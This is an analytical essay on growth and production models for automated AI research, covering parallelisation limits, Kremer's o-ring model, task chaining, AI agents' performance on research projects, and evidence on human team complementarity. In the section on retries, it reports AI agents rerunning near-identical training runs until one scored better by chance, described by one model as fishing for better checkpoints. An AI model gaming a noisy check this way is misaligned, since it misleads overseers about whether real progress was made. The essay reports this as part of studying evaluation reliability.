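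Growth models already allow for part of this through λ, the exponent for duplicated work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ to 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68%. The weakness of a constant λ is that every later doubling has the same proportional effect. The paper acknowledges that a growing population of AI researchers might first do the work that is easiest to parallelise, in which case λ would fall as the population grew.

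The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gains from adding agents on hard problems look logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic gains, going from 1,000 to 10,000 agents adds only as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller percentage gain. Naam contrasts this with a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6. That implies an exponent on labour of about 1.4, nearly twice the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

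Very large teams can do important work. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with about 10,000 agents running at once for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. But as Naam notes, we can't tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. Running the same problem with 1,000 agents would be more informative.

### Checking ideas against experiments

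Labour and compute may be poor substitutes for each other in experiments. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works without training a model, and a lab with fixed compute can train only a limited number of models. A lab also cannot replace thinking with testing every possible model. Trammell calculates that a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit, which is far too many to store, let alone test.

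Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Treating tokens as labour and experiments as output gives an elasticity of about 0.1, compared with 0.6 in the example with γ = 0.4. This calculation probably understates the elasticity, because staff use tokens for many things besides experiments, and a lab that is short of compute may use extra thinking to choose better experiments instead of running more.

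Forethought replies to the objection that experiments, rather than chips, are the scarce input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. A lab can also improve AI in other ways, such as extrapolating from small experiments or improving its data, and can choose whichever method needs the least compute. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research around these methods in days or weeks. Jones shows how Cobb-Douglas can emerge when producers can choose among many methods, so a limit on one research method need not limit research as a whole. Much depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models.

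### Epoch AI's model of parallel research

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, has built a formal model of the problems of sequence and coordination. It starts from the assumption that λ is constant. If the engineers at a robot factory need a year to double its productivity and λ = 3/4, the standard formula predicts that about two million such teams could do it in ten minutes. Trammell thinks that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

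The model therefore includes parallelisation technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide their work, do it simultaneously, coordinate and combine the results. For the factory, it could be an accurate simulator of the production line, on which engineers could test many changes at once. For an AI lab, it could be software that coordinates teams of agents. Effective research input, E, is the smaller of raw research input, R, and the amount that the parallelisation technology can absorb, P:

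$$E=\min\{R,P\}$$

This is a Leontief function. If R is smaller, extra researchers help as they do in the standard model, but if P is smaller, they add nothing until the technology improves.

The elasticity of substitution here is zero between research inputs and the means of organising them, but within R, labour and compute can still combine as in Cobb-Douglas. A Leontief function of labour and compute would be much harder to defend, since a lab that is short of chips can run smaller experiments and a lab that is short of people can automate its searches. More chips raise output when compute is the bottleneck, but doubling both chips and researchers achieves nothing when the bottleneck is parallelisation.

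To see what this means for growth, put E into the idea production function and divide by the level of technology, A. The growth rate is

$$g=\theta\left(\frac{\min\{R,P\}}{B}\right)^{\lambda},\qquad B=A^{(1-\phi)/\lambda}$$

B is the research effort needed to keep growth steady as ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates only while effective research input rises faster than B.

In the usual story of self-improving AI, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises with A. Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If P grows at least as fast as R, the standard result still holds. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technological frontier, B, an explosion happens more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

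For illustration, set φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, let R grow in proportion to A, and start everything at 1. By the time technology has improved a hundredfold, R is 100 and B is about 22. The growth rate then depends on P:

| How P grows | P after a hundredfold improvement in technology | Growth rate relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to A | 100 | 3.2 times |
| As A^0.8 | 40 | 1.6 times |
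| As A^(2/3) | 22 | Unchanged |
| As A^0.5 | 10 | 0.56 times |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In the paper that accompanies the Epoch article, Trammell writes that many parameters that matter for AI have not yet been estimated.

If Trammell's model is right, forecasters can also learn less from history. They usually judge whether an explosion is possible by comparing the past growth of algorithm quality with that of research inputs. If quality grew more slowly than inputs, self-improvement on fixed hardware does not explode in Trammell's model either. If quality grew faster, whether it explodes still depends on P. Trammell thinks that P has usually kept up with research inputs, in which case the limit would not show up in past data. Historical evidence would then be hard to use either for or against the model.

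Coordination costs tend to build up gradually, so a CES function of R and P with a low elasticity of substitution is probably more realistic than a strict minimum. P can also change quickly, because a lab can assign AI researchers to improve its simulators and coordination software, although Trammell notes that this research faces the same limits as any other. Switching from human to AI researchers might produce a large one-off jump in P, since copies of a model can share code, context and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

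Trammell proposes testing the idea by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and a fixed period to work on it. If λ is constant, each doubling of the group should multiply progress by the same factor. If parallelisation is the limit, the gains should run out at some group size, and better coordination tools should raise that size. The period has to be fixed because further improvements get harder to find, which could otherwise look like a limit on parallel work. The accompanying paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Researchers could have found improvements in parallel if they work independently of each other, but probably had to find strongly interacting ones one after another.

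## What does the o-ring model add?

Trammell's model limits how many researchers can usefully work on a problem at once, while the o-ring model concerns how well each of them does their part. It takes its name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. A research project can fail in the same way, since unsuitable data may make months of good coding and analysis worthless.

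### Multiplying qualities

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models a firm that needs n tasks to make a product and puts one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives their work on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or someone who always costs it 5% of its value. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so the shares multiply, and expected output is

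$$E(y)=k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i\right)nB$$

Here k is capital, α is its exponent, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. With capital fixed, the product of the qualities gives output as a fraction of what a perfect team would produce:

| Project | Output relative to a perfect team |
| --- | --- |
| Ten steps at 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Nine perfect steps and one at 0.5 | 0.50 |
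| Fifty steps at 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Fifty steps at 0.9 | 0.005 |

Long projects are far more sensitive to quality than short ones. Raising the quality of every step from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the output of a ten-step project by 2.6 and the output of a fifty-step project by 117.

It is hard to say how many steps a real project has. Kremer points out that a waiter's job could count as one task with a q of 0.97 or three tasks with a q of about 0.99 each. Splitting a job into smaller pieces doesn't make it riskier, and n rises only when there are more ways for the product to go wrong.

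Firms also choose how complicated a product to attempt. Suppose that B rises with n because complicated products are worth more. Output per worker is then proportional to q^n B(n), and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$-\ln q=\frac{B'(n)}{B(n)}$$

If B(n) is the square root of n, for example, the best number of tasks is about 5 when q is 0.9 and about 50 when q is 0.99. A lab whose AI systems made a tenth as many mistakes might therefore take on much longer projects, rather than more projects of the same length.

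### Why good workers end up together

In Kremer's formula, the gain from raising one worker's quality is proportional to the product of the other workers' qualities. A firm that already has good workers gains most from adding another, so it outbids other firms for good workers. In equilibrium, each firm employs workers of similar quality to one another.

In an o-ring model with two tasks, a pair's output is the product of its workers' qualities. Two workers of quality a and two of quality b produce a² + b² in total when paired like with like, and 2ab when paired a with b. The difference is (a−b)², which is positive whenever the qualities differ. With qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, matched pairs produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, and mixed pairs produce 0.90.

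If the best AI researchers cluster in a few labs, that would be only weak evidence for the o-ring model. Kremer shows that the same sorting occurs under any symmetric production function in which one worker's quality raises the value of another's, including functions with diminishing returns to skill. Good workers may also seek each other out because they learn more from good colleagues.

### A close relative of Cobb-Douglas

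People often treat the o-ring model as the opposite of Cobb-Douglas. But with capital and the number of tasks fixed, taking logarithms gives

$$\ln y=\text{constant}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

The o-ring product is a Cobb-Douglas function of the qualities, with an exponent of one on each, so the elasticity of substitution between any two qualities is one. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) combines the two forms. Each worker's output is the square root of the product of two skills, which is Cobb-Douglas, and the firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs, as in Kremer. The firm's output is therefore a Cobb-Douglas function of all the skills, with an exponent of one half on each.

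The o-ring model differs from the usual Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute in how inputs enter. Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good chef or advertising copywriter with two mediocre ones, whereas adding up workers' efficiency units assumes that it can. In the o-ring model, putting more people on a step therefore does nothing for its quality.

Quality also has a maximum of one, whereas inputs such as labour have no upper limit. If one of ten steps has a quality of 0.5, output cannot exceed half its maximum, however good the other nine are.

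Finally, the o-ring model gives each step's quality an exponent of one, however many steps there are, so halving the quality of one step halves output. A Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns and ten equally important inputs gives each an exponent of 0.1, so halving one input lowers output by only 7%. Kremer imagines an economy in which quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, compared with 13% in the ten-input Cobb-Douglas case. The return to skill in every other task also falls by 75%, so workers in those tasks have less reason to train.

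Because of those exponents, a 1% improvement in quality at every step raises the output of a ten-step project by about 10%. If AI research works like this, a slightly better model could be worth much more to a lab than many extra copies of the old one. However, Kremer also gives a version in which the exponents add up to less than one, and expects the right version to vary by industry. Data on scientific teams can partly show which version fits research.

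### When a machine takes over one task

Workers in Kremer's model have a fixed quality at their task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead give a worker several tasks and a fixed amount of time to divide among them. A machine performs the tasks it takes over at a given quality, and the worker can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this reallocation of time the focus mechanism.

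Suppose a worker has four tasks and one unit of time, and the quality of each task is twice the time spent on it, up to a maximum of one. Spending a quarter of the time on each gives a quality of 0.5 per task and an output of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. Now add machines that do a task at a quality of 0.5, exactly as well as the worker did:

| Tasks automated | Worker's time per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
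| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | none left | none left | 0.0625 |

The first machine more than doubles output, although it is no better than the worker. Even a machine with a quality of 0.22 would raise output slightly. But a third machine halves output, because the worker is already doing the last two tasks perfectly and more time would not improve them.

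The example illustrates all three of Gans and Goldfarb's results. One is that comparing worker and machine task by task is misleading, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Another is that firms may adopt machines in bundles. If each machine costs 0.09 units of output, buying just one is not worthwhile, because it adds only 0.086. Two together add 0.188 and cost 0.18, so a firm would go straight from none to two. A small drop in the price of machines or a small improvement in their quality can therefore cause a sudden jump in automation.

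Gans and Goldfarb also show that partial automation can raise labour income, because the worker's time on the remaining tasks becomes more valuable. That ends when machines can do every task. In the last row of the table, output is back where it started, but the firm no longer needs the worker. Imas makes a similar argument in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and adds that jobs with few tasks are most at risk, since firms have more reason to pay the cost of adopting AI if it can replace the whole job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

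The gain depends heavily on how much extra time improves quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the first machine raises output by 54% instead of 137%. If quality depends on skill alone, as in Kremer's model, the machine adds nothing. An AI system that takes over a researcher's coding will therefore help much more if the researcher uses the time saved to choose better experiments. A researcher with poor scientific judgement may not choose better experiments even with an extra day to think.

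### Letting AI run several steps in a row

In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer and colleagues add the order of the steps. A firm must complete every step, and it can have a worker do a step by hand or have AI do it and a worker check the result. It can also use what they call an AI chain, in which AI runs several consecutive steps and a worker checks only the final output. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse them and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report.

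If AI succeeds at a step with probability q and each attempt takes the worker t hours to prompt and check, the step takes t/q hours on average, because the worker repeats it until it succeeds. A chain takes

$$\frac{t_{\text{last}}}{\prod_i q_i}$$

hours, where t_last is the time needed to prompt and check the last step. The o-ring product now appears in the cost of the work instead of its value, since a failure means another attempt and not a ruined product.

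The best length for a chain depends on how reliable the AI is. The next table gives the average number of checks that a ten-step project needs:

| AI's success rate per step | Check every step | Two chains of five | One chain of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

A chain can therefore include steps that AI does badly. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps (the paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so hours are used here for illustration). The first takes a worker 25 hours by hand. AI does it reliably, but checking it on its own would take another 25 hours. The second takes 6 hours by hand, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third is easy for AI and quick to check. If each step is assigned separately to whichever of the two takes less time, the worker does the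 first two and the total is 35.4 hours. If AI runs all three and the worker checks only the final result, the total is 15.6 hours, even though the second step alone would take less time by hand.

The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 hours. If the suitable steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them and finish in about 24 hours.

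The gains from better AI are also uneven. While the firm keeps the same arrangement, each improvement in AI saves less time than the one before. When AI becomes reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile, the return to further improvement jumps. A forecaster who extrapolates from a period without reorganisation could therefore underestimate later gains.

The model counts the worker's time but not the resources AI uses in its attempts. That is reasonable for drafting reports, but in AI research each attempt might be a training run, and the 15.6-hour chain takes about four attempts on average. The model also assumes that a check at the end reveals whether the chain succeeded, but someone reading a polished report may not notice that the AI fetched the wrong data.

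To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of how well AI can do various work tasks with Anthropic's data on which tasks AI already does. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. A given kind of step was more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI use was lower where those steps were scattered.

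These findings are consistent with chaining, but neighbouring steps may also resemble each other in ways the ratings miss. Comparing similar steps across different workflows only partly addresses that problem. None of the findings tests whether qualities multiply, and the documented processes are ordinary business operations, not research.

In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions about how firms differ, firms with fixed input requirements can together behave like a CES function of manual labour, AI-assisted labour and capital. When AI-assisted labour gets cheaper, firms that use a lot of it become more profitable and produce a larger share of output, so the economy shifts towards it without any firm having to change its own mix of inputs. An elasticity of substitution estimated for an economy can therefore be well above zero even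 if no single project can replace one input with another.

### AI agents on whole research projects

AI agents now do well at some parts of research and badly at others, which makes them a natural test of the o-ring model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took research questions from two unpublished conference submissions about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on AI use and experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both rejections.

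The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans intervened mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they dropped good hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

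In o-ring terms, most steps had a high q, one or two had a very low q, and the papers were poor as a result. A Leontief function, or CES with a low σ, would predict much the same, because good coding can't make up for bad judgement in those models either. Telling the models apart would require varying the quality of the steps separately, for example by letting experts choose the direction for agents with different levels of coding skill. If qualities multiply, as in the o-ring model, better judgement should raise the value of the papers by the same percentage at every level of coding skill.

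Two projects are also a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, and they saw similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. Bad judgement also didn't destroy all the value, since both graders found minor results that interested them.

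*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test with a numerical target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

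Carrying out an idea was a weak step as well as having one, unlike in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several negative experiments.

Agents' success rates also vary a lot within a single lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. If a project needed one task of each kind and nobody corrected the agents, it would succeed about 7% of the time. Doubling the lowest rate would double that figure, while raising the monitoring rate to 100% would increase it by only 27%. In practice, people step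 in when agents fail, so a lab using agents would succeed far more often than 7% of the time.

These rates are rising quickly. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

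### Trying again

Critics of the o-ring model can reply that an agent that fails at a step can often try again. With a success rate of 0.5 per step, a ten-step project succeeds 0.1% of the time. But if the agent can tell whether each step worked and has up to m tries at it, the step's quality becomes

$$Q=1-(1-q)^m$$

Five tries at each step raise Q to 0.97 and the whole project's chance of success to 73%. Ten tries raise it to 99%. More labour therefore raises quality here, contrary to Kremer's assumption, and doing so takes little extra work. With unlimited tries, the project takes an average of 20 single-step attempts. An agent that could check only the finished product would need about 1,000 complete runs, or 10,000 steps.

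Kremer considers a case like this, in which two workers share a critical task such as flying an aeroplane, and one takes over if the other fails. It is then better to pair a strong worker with a weak one than to pair workers of equal quality. With two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5, mixed pairs each succeed 95% of the time, for an expected 1.90 successes over two flights. Matched pairs succeed 99% and 75% of the time, for an expected 1.74. Kremer suggests that letting firms choose how many workers to put on a task may reconcile the o-ring model with the usual practice of adding up labour. This choice matters more with AI labour, because a lab can run extra copies of a model far more cheaply than it can hire backup researchers.

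I think this reply succeeds where failures are easy to detect.

Programmers can run tests on their code, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, as in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent set-up similar to theirs had earlier built and released an iPhone app by itself. They also expect rapid progress on goals that are easy to measure, such as making AI systems more efficient.

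Retries help much less when the check is unreliable. Suppose it always passes good work but also passes 10% of bad work. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts and retries each step until the check passes will get 91% of steps right, so a ten-step project will succeed 39% of the time. Allowing more tries cannot improve on that, because the agent stops as soon as the check passes.

Owen and Bye found a clear case of this, in which both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". With enough reruns, even a useless method will pass a noisy test. Mistakes can also escape notice in everyday work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work agents appear to have finished can need substantial human correction.

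The formula for Q also assumes that each try has a fresh chance of success. If every step has a 10% chance of being beyond the agent's abilities, no number of retries will raise the success rate of a ten-step project above 35%. Kirgis and colleagues' agents seem to have had this problem. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The two agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again with a new approach. Both had enough budget for more tries, since they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

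It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing it on good and bad papers would show whether it can tell them apart, and so whether a lab could use it to select the best of many attempts.

Even a reliable check may require training a model, in which case each retry uses compute as well as labour. If one test takes 100 GPU-hours, the 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch's experiment allow 30 tries, however many agents are available to suggest ideas.

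## How strongly do knowledge workers depend on one another?

There is far more evidence from human research teams than from AI agents on whether a weak member holds back a strong one, because papers and patents record who worked with whom. About 90% of science and engineering papers have more than one author. *Superstar Teams* (Freund, 2024) cites a common explanation for the rise of research teams: as the frontier of a field gets harder to reach, scientists specialise more narrowly and need colleagues who know other things.

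If colleagues' abilities simply add up, a strong researcher loses little by working with a weak one, whereas in the o-ring model the weak partner can waste most of the strong one's work. Economists have tried to test which is more accurate by following people as they move between teams, studying the effects of a collaborator's death, and comparing the wages of people with different coworkers.

### A CES function of people

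Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (not the growth economist Charles Jones) did the largest study, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). It covers 24 million research papers and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person an index, a, for the citation impact of that person's work alone, and modelled the impact of a team of n people as

$$Y=\beta_n\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

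The multiplier β_n is the advantage of a team of n over one person. The rest is a generalised mean of the members' abilities, which is a CES function with equal weights. As before, ρ = 0 is the Cobb-Douglas case. In an average of abilities, ρ can also be above one, and if it is very large, only the strongest member matters.

In the median field, ρ was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents. The formula σ = 1/(1−ρ) turns these into elasticities of about 0.40 and 0.51, both well below the Cobb-Douglas value of one. Suppose that one author's solo work typically gets 10 citations and another's gets 2. Their average, before the multiplier for teamwork, depends on ρ as follows:

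| ρ | σ | Average of 10 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (abilities add up) | infinite | 6.0 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 4.5 |
| −0.95 (median patent field) | 0.51 | 3.4 |
| −1.49 (median paper field) | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| minus infinity (weakest member decides) | 0 | 2.0 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that ρ was below one in every field. That is strong evidence against models that add up team members' abilities, but only a ρ below zero would be evidence against Cobb-Douglas in a given field.

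On papers, two equally able people working together had 2.05 times the impact of one working alone. On patents, they had 1.44 times the impact. With ρ = −1.49, the two authors in the table would therefore get about 6 citations for a joint paper, three times the weaker author's usual figure but less than the stronger author's 10. At these values, a joint paper beats the stronger author's solo work only if the partner's index is at least 35% of the stronger author's. For patents, the threshold is 53%.

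If a joint paper takes each of two equal authors as long as a solo paper would, they get 2.05 citations together for every 2 they would get apart. Two equal inventors get only 1.44 for every 2. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that in every field, people tend to work with others of similar impact, as in Kremer's matching result.

All of these estimates concern substitution between people in a team, not between tasks or between labour and compute. With ρ = −1.49, making one member of an equal pair infinitely able raises the pair's output by only 59%. That 59% is not a limit on what unlimited AI labour could do with a fixed number of chips, since a lab with more labour can also form more teams.

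### Two meanings of complementarity

Economists who study teams usually call workers complementary when one worker's ability raises the value of another's, a property called supermodularity. This condition is weaker than requiring σ to be below one, and Cobb-Douglas meets it. For example, if two workers with abilities a and b produce the square root of ab, raising a from 1 to 4 adds 1 to output when b is 1 and 3 when b is 9. Every generalised mean with ρ below one is supermodular, so a finding of supermodularity counts against a model that adds up abilities but doesn't rule out Cobb-Douglas.

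Comparing mixed pairs with matched pairs is more informative. If output follows a generalised mean of the workers' abilities with exponent ρ, a mixed pair's output is the mean, with the same exponent, of the two matched pairs' outputs. Suppose two strong researchers produce 16 together and two weak ones produce 4. A strong and a weak researcher together should produce 10 if abilities add up, 8 under Cobb-Douglas and 6.4 if ρ is −1.

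### Economists and inventors in pairs

*Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) estimated what such pairs produce. The method starts with solo work. If an economist's solo articles give a good idea of their ability, their joint articles with a second economist provide evidence about the second economist's ability. The second economist's work with a third then provides evidence about the third, and so on through the network of coauthors.

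Bonhomme studied 6,509 economists who published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999. He measured output by journal quality and began with a model in which coauthors' abilities add up. Differences between authors explained 33% of the variation in output for solo articles and 19% for articles with two authors. For two-author articles, the tendency of similar authors to work together explained another 17%. More than half of the variation came from other factors, such as luck or the merits of a particular project.

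That much noise makes it hard to judge one person from a handful of articles. Without a correction for it, the estimated contribution of differences between authors would have been 69% too high for pairs. Bonhomme says his approach differs from Ahmadpoor and Jones's because it accounts for these other factors explicitly.

In the additive model, a good coauthor adds the same amount whoever the other author is. To relax this assumption, Bonhomme sorted authors into four types and estimated average output for each combination of types, without assuming a formula for how they combine. The estimated average was 23.3 for two economists of the top type, 3.8 for two of the third type, and 10.1 for one of each. The two matched pairs total about 27, compared with about 20 for two mixed pairs.

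Among the two lowest types, by contrast, mixed pairs produced more than matched pairs. Two economists of the lowest type produced 0.59, as did two of the second-lowest, while one of each produced 0.84. An allocation that maximised total output would put top economists together but would not sort the rest that way.

Bonhomme repeated the exercise for inventors of US computer and communications patents, with citations as output. The next table compares the estimates for pairs that include a top-type member with the predictions of three formulas, calculated from the output of matched pairs:

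| Partner of a top-type member | Abilities add up | Cobb-Douglas | Ahmadpoor and Jones's median ρ | Estimated output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economist, third type | 13.6 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| Economist, second type | 12.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Economist, lowest type | 12.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| Inventor, third type | 70 | 56 | 44 | 53 |
| Inventor, second type | 62 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| Inventor, lowest type | 60 | 30 | 15 | 14 |

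Cobb-Douglas comes closest in four of the six rows. The other two rows involve the lowest type and depart from Cobb-Douglas in opposite directions. They are probably the least reliable, since the lowest type makes up only 6% of the inventors, and pairs of top and bottom economists are very rare in a version of the model that includes team formation. The o-ring product makes the same predictions as Cobb-Douglas here, so this comparison is not evidence for one over the other.

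This is a rough check on one academic field and one class of patents, but it weakens the case for assuming that a σ of 0.4 holds for colleagues in general. Economics and computing may have less complementarity than the median field, or the two studies' results may differ because they handle noise differently. Both studies are evidence against simply adding up team members' abilities, but only Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimates are clear evidence against Cobb-Douglas.

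The two studies also give different estimates of the advantage of working in pairs. In Bonhomme's additive model, two economists of equal ability produce 34% more than one alone, and two inventors produce 8% more, compared with Ahmadpoor and Jones's 105% for papers and 44% for patents. The figures are not directly comparable because, when team members differ in ability, a generalised mean with a negative ρ is lower than the ordinary average and so needs a larger multiplier to match the same output.

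Interactions between coauthors, meaning everything an additive model leaves out, explained only about 2% of the variation in output for pairs of economists and 5 to 8% for pairs of inventors. These shares understate how much the choice of formula could matter, because similar people tend to work together and the data contain few of the unequal pairs for which the formulas predict different output. CES and Cobb-Douglas are hard to distinguish in ordinary data on labour and capital for much the same reason.

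Bonhomme also applied the inventor types estimated from 1995 to 1999 data to patents from 2000 to 2005. Pairs of top inventors still did better than other combinations, although the differences between types were smaller.

### When a collaborator dies

People choose their collaborators, and they may choose differently for promising projects. A sudden death changes a team for reasons unrelated to the project.

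*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found that after an elite US life scientist died suddenly, collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5 to 8%. Of the 10,349 elite scientists in the sample, 112 had died suddenly while still active in research. On average, these stars died at 57, having published 139 papers and worked with 47 coauthors. The study followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a collaborator, and compared the collaborators with similar scientists whose star coauthors had not died.

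Close and recent collaborators saw a slightly larger fall than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. It should have been much larger if the collaborators had mainly lost a skill that their current projects needed. The fall was larger for collaborators who worked on topics close to the star's and for collaborators of the most highly cited stars. It was no larger when the star had good connections to research funders. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

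This dependence differs from the kind in the o-ring model. An idea from a colleague in another laboratory can help several projects at once, even if the colleague works on none of them. In a growth model, the idea would belong more in the stock of knowledge than in the function that combines workers' labour.

The decline among collaborators may also overstate the loss to science. According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, outsiders publish more in a field after a star's death, while the star's collaborators publish less. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leaders while the star is alive.

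Inventors' patenting and earnings fall after a collaborator dies. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after an inventor's early death, co-inventors had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents and earned 4% less. An earlier version of the paper was based on 4,714 such deaths.

Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption to the firm, the loss of contacts and the loss of a more able mentor as the main explanations. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other by working together. Azoulay and colleagues studied faculty members, who mostly had their own laboratories, so it makes sense that losing a teammate mattered less to them.

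Experience working together complicates the estimates from papers and patents. Bonhomme's model leaves out anything specific to a team, so two inventors who have worked together for ten years could look like a pair with unusually complementary abilities.

Neither study of deaths yields a value for σ. Taken literally, Cobb-Douglas and any CES function with a negative ρ imply that a team produces nothing once it loses an essential member. The survivors' output fell by no more than 15%, because most of them had other projects and could find new partners. To estimate how much a lab depends on one person, a forecaster therefore has to consider how easily the lab can reorganise, as well as how the current team works.

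### Evidence from wages and house sales

Wages are another way to measure how much coworkers depend on one another. Using records of German workers and their employers, Freund found that being more able raises a worker's pay by more when their coworkers are also able. The effect is stronger in occupations with complex tasks and has more than doubled since the mid-1980s.

Freund explains this by specialisation. If a brilliant statistician works with a weak programmer, the statistician has to spend time fixing code, and that time is more valuable than a mediocre statistician's would be. Freund derives a CES function for the team's output from a model in which firms divide tasks among specialised workers with limited time. The more a worker's ability varies between tasks, the lower σ is.

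On this account, σ can change when work is reorganised, and an estimate from human specialists may not apply to AI. Identical copies of an AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they are perfect substitutes, even if the model is much better at some tasks than others.

Freund's evidence is indirect. The study treats each workplace as a single team, covers the whole German economy instead of research, and uses a model to infer production from wages. The estimated loss from poor matching is also modest. In the 2010s, output per person was 2.2% lower than it would have been if workers of similar ability had always worked together.

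Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues (2019), in *Production and learning in teams*, also found a supermodular production function in US data on workers and firms, but with workers learning from more knowledgeable coworkers and not being dragged down by less knowledgeable ones. They conclude that workers are sorted too much by skill, which leaves the less skilled with too few chances to learn. A team that produces less this year may therefore raise later output more, and none of the production functions so far accounts for this.

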